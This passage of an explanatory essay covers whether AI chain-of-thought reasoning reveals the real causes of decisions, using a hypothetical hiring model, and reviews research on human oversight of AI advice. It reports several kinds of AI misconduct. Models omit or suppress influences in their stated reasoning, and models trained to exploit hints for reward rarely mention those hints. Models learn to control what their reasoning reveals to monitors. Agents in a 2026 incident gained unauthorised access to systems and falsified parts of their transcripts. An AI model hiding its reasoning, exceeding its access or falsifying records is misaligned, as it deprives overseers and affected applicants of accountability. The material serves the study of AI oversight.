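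The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, even one from the same developer.

The two scoring methods differed most on the professor's hint. The keyword search counted any mention of it, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. A model could mention the professor's opinion, go through the options as if weighing them independently, and end up at the professor's answer. That trace would still be useful to a reviewer because it mentions a factor they can remove from the prompt to see whether the answer changes. The keyword count is therefore the relevant one for finding factors to test.

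By Claude's count, models acknowledged the influence of their own earlier answer least often. If an employer's software gives the model last year's decision, the stated reasoning may therefore not reveal that decision's influence. Young suggests that models report deferring to an authority or an earlier commitment less readily than they report something that looks like cheating, which their training may have taught them to flag.

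All these hints are sentences that a model can quote, but a model has no such sentence to quote for a bias it learned in training. Chen's team also tested models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward, and these models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. If a hiring model learned from past decisions to mark down women, its reasoning could mention that bias less often than the rates in the table suggest.

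### Thinking traces and answers

Reasoning models produce a thinking trace (the chain of thought) and then an answer for the user. Young searched each for words connected with the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the traces contained such words, but only about 28.6% of the answers did.

| Model | Hint words in thinking trace | Hint words in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 93.0% | 0.0% |
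| Step-3.5-Flash (StepFun) | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 99.3% | 79.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B's traces almost always mentioned the hints that changed its answers, but someone who read only the answers would never have seen them mentioned. Young describes this as suppression, which may be too strong, since the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Asking each model afterwards whether anything in the prompt had affected its choice would help to distinguish brevity from concealment. The percentages are approximate because keyword matching is crude, but the 93-point gap between traces and answers is far too large for that to matter.

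The reason for the omission makes little difference to a reviewer. A reviewer who sees only what the rejected nurse received, an answer and perhaps a paragraph of explanation, is missing the reasoning trace, which is the more informative part of the record. Many developers show outsiders a summary of the trace instead. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objected that users of OpenAI's o3 tended to see only a sanitised summary of its chain of thought, and argued that outside auditors need more than this to evaluate a model already in use.

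Young did not test summaries, and their value depends on what the summariser keeps. Suppose the trace mentions an improper factor in 90% of the cases where it mattered, and the summary keeps half of those mentions. The reviewer would see the factor in 45% of those cases and could not tell the other 55% from decisions where it played no part. The developer also controls the summariser and can change it without changing the model. Access to a model's reasoning is therefore much more useful to outsiders if it covers raw traces saved when the model made its recommendations.

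### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments test only whether a model reports a known influence, which is narrower than faithfulness. A model's computation spreads over billions of operations, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. Reasoning that omits the hint may still describe part of what the model did, so the omission doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false.

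The researchers first reproduced the usual result. With three small open-weight models and three kinds of hint, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the model had switched its answer. They then applied other tests to the same cases.

One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing to it. By this measure, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains contributed to the answer in many settings, and 60% did in one. A second test trains the model to forget a single reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes when it responds without a chain of thought. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable chains contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The two tests often disagreed about which models did well.

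Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen responses does so is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For one small Gemma model with the professor hint, this rose to nearly 90% at k = 16, but it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. More samples hardly helped the small models when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares marking the right option. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the failure to mention the professor was incompleteness, because a model that never represented the hint in its reasoning would not start to mention it after more attempts.

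This is their weakest evidence. The formula rises with k for any model that mentions the hint some of the time. If 10 of 100 responses mention it, the formula gives 10% for one response and 84% for 16, even if the model mentions hints at random. They reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But a hint that almost no response mentions gives a nearly flat line under either explanation. The employer also acted on only one response, so mentions in 15 others that nobody generated would not help the nurse. A reviewer can still use the method to find factors to test, by running the same résumé 16 times and reading all the traces.

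Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning written without the hint, and c_h the reasoning written with it. The function p gives the probability of the hinted answer for a particular combination of question and reasoning. Then

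$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\big]$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the reasoning it produced. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving out the hint but pasting in the reasoning written under its influence raises the probability from 10% to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points. The reasoning therefore raises the probability more than the hint does directly, even though it never mentions the hint.

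With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer and did not only justify one already settled. When metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, which is consistent with models rationalising more when they already have the answer. The experiments with two larger models were more limited and gave partly different results. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the reasoning counteracted the hint.

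Zaman and Srivastava checked the AI judge that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint and found it unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it caught only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the first two tests on chains containing no hint words, and their findings held.

The dispute is partly about what "faithful" means. If the question is whether a chain of thought takes part in the model's computation, its failure to mention the hint doesn't settle it. But a reviewer handling a complaint needs to know which factors caused the decision. Suppose the hiring model reads that it rejected the nurse last year, writes that the nurse's experience is thin, and rejects the nurse because of what it has just written. The reasoning did cause the rejection, and every sentence in it may be true. But the reviewer would believe that the decision was about experience, and the nurse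 would spend a year gaining more of it for nothing. If a faithful explanation must name the factors that caused the output, this one is unfaithful because it omits the earlier rejection. An omission is especially serious when the employer may not lawfully use the missing factor.

### Reasoning that the task requires

Researchers who want to use chains of thought for safety now mostly aim for monitorability rather than complete faithfulness. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought that omits a good deal can still reveal a plan to cheat.

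Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a trace might be informative even if nobody has trained the model to be candid. Within a single token, information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers, 80 in the Llama 3 model. A result from a late layer can get back to the first layer only if the model writes something down and reads it. On a task with enough successive steps, the model therefore has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and it can't solve the problem if it leaves out the important steps.

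A model doesn't need to write out its reasoning for an easy task, because it can reach its decision within its layers. Korbak and colleagues think the reasoning it does write can still be useful, because models often have a habit of thinking out loud. But training can change that habit more easily than it can remove a need to reason in text. Evidence from Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) fits this distinction. They shortened chains of thought and inserted mistakes, and Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially by task.

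The boundary depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by how long a person would need to do the same work. It suggests that about three minutes of such work might be enough for some one-off decisions, such as whether to follow an instruction or which of several visible options to take, but probably not for complex plans. The estimate is a lower bound, and the amount of work models can do this way is growing exponentially.

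A hiring model can probably choose between "interview" and "reject" for one résumé without writing out its reasoning. If so, its trace is closer to an optional rationale than to working memory, and a reviewer should give it less weight than the trace of a model that spent an hour comparing policy options. The reviewer can check by running the hiring model on a few hundred résumés with no reasoning allowed. If it makes nearly all the same recommendations, it did not need the reasoning to reach them. The reasoning may still have had some influence when it was present, but it did not have to include the real causes.

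### Requiring a rationale for hiring decisions

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether making 18 models explain themselves made them fairer to job applicants. They generated a neutral résumé with no name for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The additions suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or white man or woman, and none was a job requirement. The models could infer the intended ethnicity and gender from these details with high accuracy.

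In one setting the model chose between an altered résumé and its neutral original, and in the other it scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Tan and colleagues ran both settings with and without asking the model to write two or three sentences of explanation before deciding. Résumés suggesting the applicant was a Chinese man did best most often, while those suggesting a Malay or Indian applicant tended to rank lowest.

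| Gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, averaged over 18 models | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of winning against the neutral résumé | 6.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Rate of reaching the top score for the job | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |

The gaps were slightly larger with a rationale, but they shrank for some models and grew for others, and none of the statistical tests for a consistent direction was significant. The study gives no good reason to think that rationales generally increase bias, or that employers can rely on them to reduce it. The effect seems to vary by model, and in the study by Karvonen and Marks it also varied with the prompt.

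Tan and colleagues did not check whether the rationales mentioned the added details, so their study does not measure faithfulness. It still matters for audits. If asking for an explanation can change a model's recommendations, an employer who turns explanations on for the reviewer and off for ordinary applicants is giving the reviewer a different system from the one used on applicants.

### How the evidence is changing

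In its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked. But it warned that they relied on properties of current systems, including reasoning in text, that developers might not preserve. It also identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had seen many of these properties weaken in AISI's tests of new models.

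凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that the hardest mathematics problems models could solve without written working would now take a strong student several times longer than before. Recent models were also better at controlling what their reasoning revealed when testers instructed them to, but struggled to do so over very long texts. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

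*當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀 AI推理追蹤的審計危機與可控性焦慮* (張, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in a blog post that internal evaluations showed a decline in the company's ability to monitor models through their chains of thought.

Design choices can increase how much reasoning a model leaves unwritten. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes recurrent depth, a technique that lets OpenAI's Astra model reason outside the usual written sequence. This weakens the argument from working memory, because a model that can repeat its internal computation has less need to write down intermediate results.

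Results from hint experiments can go out of date, because a newer model's stated reasoning may report the real causes more or less reliably than its predecessor's. In Young's study, the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models acknowledged hints more often than the older ones. But a model can acknowledge hints more often while relying less on its written reasoning to reach an answer. A reviewer who has a good acknowledgement rate for a hiring model should repeat the experiment when the maker replaces that model.

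### Unreadable reasoning and the law

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinise. They start from the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), they and two co-authors had already called for AI agents designed to obey human laws.

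The argument is strongest where purpose matters legally. An agent could delete a log to free up space or to hide a break-in, and the action would be the same. If the agent wrote down why, investigators have evidence they couldn't get from the action alone.

The investigation at OpenAI supports this. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days there and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. They couldn't question the main model afterwards, so they couldn't use the usual alternative of changing the input and running it again. If the agents had reasoned without writing, most of the evidence about their aims would not exist. However, METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

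Courts establish intent without being able to read defendants' minds. Prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence, as Just Security explains in an account of criminal liability, and in some cases they can rely on wilful blindness, where a defendant deliberately avoids learning facts that would make the conduct unlawful. A model is in one way easier to investigate than a person, because a reviewer with access to a hiring model can give it the same résumé a hundred times with one detail changed, which no court can do with a recruiter.

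It is also unclear whose intent is at issue. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the law imposes duties on persons, so it is currently uncertain how an AI could break the law. When an employer tells the hiring model to treat long career breaks as a sign of low commitment, the evidence of intent is in the prompt and in the emails of whoever wrote it, and the model's reasoning adds little. Where the legal test is the effect of a selection method, a reviewer can measure interview rates without reading any reasoning.

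Readable reasoning could even help an employer defend a discriminatory decision. A chain of thought that discusses only experience and qualifications looks like a good defence to a discrimination claim, but the hint experiments suggest that a model could easily write one when something else caused its decision. A court that took this reasoning at face value would be worse informed than one that had only the interview rates.

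O'Keefe and Winter's claim is therefore strongest for unrepeatable events involving agents that act over many steps. Those are also the cases where a model most needs to write its reasoning down. The claim is weaker for a model that makes thousands of similar recommendations, because a reviewer can test those statistically and by experiment. A developer that adopts a less readable design for speed isn't trying to avoid knowledge of a particular offence, so it probably wouldn't count as wilfully blind. That means existing doctrine may not fill the gap for agents.

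A court can use a model's readable reasoning only if someone keeps it. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, observes that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must preserve. If an employer used GPT-OSS-120B for hiring and stored only its answers, it might be keeping the part of the record where Young found no mention of the hints.

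## Experiments with people who review AI recommendations

Keeping the trace of the nurse's rejection helps only if somebody reads it and notices the error. In most companies that person would be a recruiter with other applications waiting. Recruiters may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when better evidence contradicts it.

To find out whether an explanation helps, an experiment has to measure how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. The difference shows how well they can tell them apart:

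$$D = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right}) - P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

An explanation that only persuades people makes them accept more right answers and more wrong ones, so D stays about the same. D goes up if people accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones, but an applicant whom the model wrongly rejected benefits only if people accept fewer wrong answers.

### Transparent models and large mistakes

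Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, with 1,250 people, some participants saw the model's formula as well as its prediction, others saw only the prediction, and a third group had no model. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

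People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices had the same result. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout.

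Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a similar problem among clinicians in a trial published in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, with an AI's help on some cases. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the chest X-ray. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference well within the margin of error. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so clinicians who saw them had evidence that the model was faulty.

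Explanations may add little even when the AI is useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The additional increase from the explanation was not statistically significant.

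### Showing people a language model's reasoning

Written reasoning could be more useful than a formula or a highlighted X-ray, because professionals can compare each step with what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought group scored 12.2 points higher than the group without AI, and 7.2 points higher than the group with the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

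This is good evidence that reasoning can help professionals, but it didn't help them catch more of the AI's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with the chain of thought and 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. They followed right ones 91% to 94% of the time with the chain of thought and 81% to 90% without it. GPT-4 also got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning, instead of 15, which could add up to five points to a group's score. The chain-of-thought group's advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for the quality of the advice, but not when they looked only at cases where every group had equally good advice. The list of five diagnoses was the most misleading format. Radiologists followed its first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong.

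Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who probably could not check an AI's answers themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online, 25 for each type of explanation, and gave each person eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | D, in points |
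|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones, so D rose as much as it did with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about 7 points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of that difference is also about 7 points. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgement.

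In both studies, raw reasoning helped people accept right answers but did little to help them reject wrong ones. Overall accuracy can obscure this. Suppose the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the rates in the table. People shown raw traces would accept more wrong answers than those shown two-sided arguments, but they would still judge more answers correctly overall (72% compared with 66%).

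One reason may be that people misunderstand how the sentences in a trace are connected. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from traces and had the model rewrite a later sentence each time, to see which deletions changed it. They asked 80 graduates to pick the influential sentence from four options. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the model stated the length of a sprint. Deleting an earlier remark about breaking the problem down changed that statement, but deleting the earlier sentence that gave the length did not.

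This test is demanding because a reader can follow an argument without knowing which filler phrase prompted the next line. But a reviewer makes the same kind of judgement when concluding that a line about the nurse's limited experience led to the rejection. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on reasoning with planted errors and found that their trust mostly reflected whether they agreed with the model's verdict. People who missed an error often kept relying on the model.

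People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people evaluated GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with one planted error in some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain chain of thought. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms, and to high trust with little willingness to check. In the exam study, people rated one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and raw traces 57%. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how often they followed the AI's advice on treating sepsis. High user satisfaction with a model's explanations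 is therefore very weak evidence of effective oversight.

### Biased hiring advice

Discrimination can be harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis, because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. In Kuhl and Bush (2025), *When Bias Backfires*, 294 people acted as hiring managers online and chose between pairs of candidates. They made 20 choices alone, 20 with an AI's recommendations and another 20 alone. In the middle round, 14 pairs had a man and a woman, and the AI always recommended the same gender. Some participants also saw explanations, such as that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if they had been better educated. For the mixed pairs, these explanations cited real differences between the candidates but were false, because gender had decided the recommendation.

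Participants followed the advice 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the group, and the explanations made no significant difference. Only eight people mentioned a systematic bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the AI, though the question was optional. A simple tally would have exposed the bias, since coin tosses would favour the same gender in all 14 pairs only about once in 8,000 tries.

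The explanations did seem to affect people's later choices. Among 130 participants who had compared equally qualified candidates, those who had seen no explanations shifted towards the AI's preferred gender when they chose alone again, while those who had seen explanations shifted away from it. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, but hiring is still unfair if people resist one bias by adopting the opposite one.

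People can adopt an AI's racial bias in the same way. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five applicants for an interview, with four minutes for each set. Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, they selected White and non-White applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, which means they rely on people like these participants to catch biased recommendations.

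Professional experience may not be enough for reviewers to reject discriminatory advice. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) had human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it, so changing the model did more for applicants than human review of its advice.

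### When looking is optional

When these studies included an explanation, they showed it to participants directly. If people are only offered the chance to inspect a model's reasoning, oversight also depends on whether they choose to look. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that people often pay little attention even to an explanation on the screen. They asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

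In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it because it contradicted their first choice, which the AI had agreed with. The researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. But participants generally spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

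In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), people likewise said they were less interested in an explanation when the prediction matched their expectations. This seriously weakens oversight when a recommendation is wrong but plausible. A recruiter who already suspects that the nurse's career break shows low commitment has little reason to read the reasoning trace of a model that reached the same conclusion.

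Few studies have measured how often people open an optional explanation. Some of those that have used tutoring software in which students could open an explanation of why they had received a hint. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 students opened the explanation for about three quarters of hints on average, but the rate varied widely between students. In a later study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), nine students in the comparison group did not use the explanations. Four saw no need for them, three hadn't noticed the button and two didn't want to be distracted. Other students used the explanations more when the software showed the first page automatically.

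There seem to be no comparable logs of how recruiters or doctors use a language model's reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users said they reviewed reasoning traces "sometimes" or "often". But the researchers had chosen them for their familiarity with reasoning models, and people may not report their own behavior accurately.

Even a reliable opening rate would not show whether people understood what they opened. In a study of a tool for assessing fairness, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), clicks and other usage records did not correlate with understanding. Some people clicked out of curiosity and others out of confusion. Showing the explanation automatically is also risky, because it may make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is good. *Less or More* (2025) found that, on very small devices, structured explanations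 that were always visible raised acceptance of the AI's recommendations by about seven points compared with no explanation.

Workload probably makes all of this worse. The chains of thought in the radiology study averaged 189 words, which take about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Reading one for each of 10,000 applicants would take 131 hours, more than three working weeks, without checking any of their claims. Kuhl and Bush cite earlier research in which time pressure increased automation bias, but the recent experiments rarely vary workload. Every participant in the racial-bias study had four minutes, so its results can't show whether more time would have helped.

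### Human review as a safeguard

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 such policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they cannot do. The requirement can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. An employer could answer the nurse's complaint by saying that a recruiter had approved the rejection, even if that recruiter approved almost everything. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's observation that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

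Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the system.

The main reply is that oversight can work better if it is designed to make people think. One method is to have them decide before they see the AI's advice. As Spillner and colleagues recount, Green and Chen found in 2019 that this improved the joint performance of people and AI. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that this and other ways of forcing people to think reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked these methods less. The apartment experiments fit this evidence, since people who saw the formula were better at correcting its large mistakes if they had first estimated the prices themselves. In another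 of the experiments, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

Training and accountability may also help. In the racial-bias study, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. This made them 13% more likely to select applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Small payments may not be enough. Palod and colleagues paid all participants 25 cents for each correct judgement, but they still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

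Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's advice can also make that advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came early but did little once doctors had formed a hypothesis. In the dropout study, participants decided first, and their accuracy then rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI, which was right 73% of the time.

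More disagreement with the AI does not necessarily mean better oversight either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who overrode a hiring test more often tended to make worse hires. The review also argues that human review is weak evidence of control unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

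These results weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they support the demand for evidence. An employer could meet that demand by inserting known errors among real recommendations and measuring how many its recruiters catch.

### Longer reviews by experts

In these experiments, people judge one recommendation after another, usually in a single short session. Kuhl and Bush's participants took 28 minutes on average, and the test of how sentences in a trace are connected took about an hour. Even the radiologists had only one fixed explanation for each case, and they couldn't change a detail and rerun the model or compare its treatment of thousands of patients. An outside auditor with weeks to work could do both, so the poor results for traces don't show that such an auditor would fail to learn from traces.

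The experiments may also make ordinary reviewers look better than they are. Half of the AI's answers were wrong in the exam study, and about a quarter in the dropout study. A recruiter might see hundreds of sound recommendations before a bad one, and could easily stop checking. Comparable recent trials with other important users, such as judges or policy analysts, are also hard to find.

Auditing games come closer to an expert review, but few have used human teams. The AI agents in later games sometimes failed to use good evidence they already had. A better test would give some experienced auditors a model's internals and reasoning, give others only black-box access, and assign both groups a mix of biased and unbiased models. An audit by four people over two weeks would take 320 hours, so twenty audits would take more than three years of one person's working time. This may be why researchers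 usually recruit volunteers for an hour instead.

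## Arguments and models on access that is offered but not used

Expert reviews cost so much that most models open to inspection may never get one. The maker of the hiring model might reply that the possibility of a review is enough to keep it honest. Critics of transparency policies would say that access nobody uses does nothing for a rejected applicant. Both arguments long predate language models.

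### Seeing without the power to act

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way of governing algorithms. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power. People who expose a bad practice often hope to shame those responsible, which works only if exposure can hurt them. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, who trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness. Bovens's definition of accountability also implies that exposure alone is not enough, since it requires a forum that can impose consequences.

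Transparency also burdens individuals, who have to find the information and interpret it. The rejected nurse would need time to arrange an inspection, the skill to run the experiments, and a recognised right to require the maker to respond to the results, none of which the offer provides.

Ananny and Crawford mostly discuss information that people can already see, so their objections apply even more strongly to files nobody has opened. But they argue only that transparency is insufficient, and they accept that looking inside a system can prompt further investigation. *Transparent to whom* makes the narrower claim that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience.

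Inviting "anyone qualified" may not produce that audience. In a game theory textbook, Rasmusen (2005) imagines several witnesses to a burglary. Each gains 10 if somebody calls the police and loses 3 by making the call, so each would prefer that someone else did it. If they all reason alike, the chance that nobody calls is 9% with two witnesses and 29% with 38. For N witnesses, a benefit b and a cost c smaller than b, it is

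$$P(\text{nobody calls})=\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{N/(N-1)}$$

As N grows, this probability approaches c/b. If an inspection costs a reviewer 90% of what they would gain from it, there is about a 90% chance that nobody in a large group will inspect. If it costs more than any one reviewer would gain, nobody will. Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for an audit was very roughly $300,000, and few university researchers would gain that much from checking one hiring model. Rasmusen suggests making one particular person responsible for calling.

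Offering access that nobody uses could also do harm by making people trust the model more. Green makes a similar argument about ineffective human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

In a chatbot experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), even though checking a citation takes far less work than inspecting a model. A bad citation would have gone unnoticed more than nine times in ten. Participants who checked trusted the answers less. Some of the citations were random, and after checking those, people trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Participants may have checked the answers they already doubted, so the checking didn't necessarily cause the lower trust.

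### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known defence of oversight that looks inactive comes from political science. Critics had accused the US Congress of neglecting its duty to supervise federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that Congress preferred "fire alarm" oversight to "police patrol" oversight. In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of agencies on its own initiative. With fire alarms, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and waits for them to do so.

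Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, explain why waiting for complaints can be effective. Outsiders do the work of watching the agencies, and officials who expect a complaint may behave better from the start. Other scholars have applied the idea to courts. When one of three appeal judges dissents, the Supreme Court learns that the other two may have departed from its doctrine. The prospect of a dissent may also keep them from departing from it.

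The maker of the hiring model could likewise argue that nobody needs to inspect the model until an applicant complains. Access would then let a reviewer check the complaint quickly. With a log and permission to send queries, a reviewer can test the effect of a career break in 60 runs. Without them, the reviewer has only the nurse's account and the employer's. Cameron and Gordon reach a similar conclusion about elections, where a challenger's warnings about the incumbent can inform voters well only if voters can verify them with almost no effort or expense. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake.

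This seems to be the strongest argument for standing access, but it depends on who complains. Cameron and Gordon describe work by Prendergast on agencies that provide benefits, whose clients complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly paid. Applicants would likewise report unfair rejections but not interviews they were unfairly given. Another problem, found in research on the courts, is that a judge who dissents too readily may be ignored.

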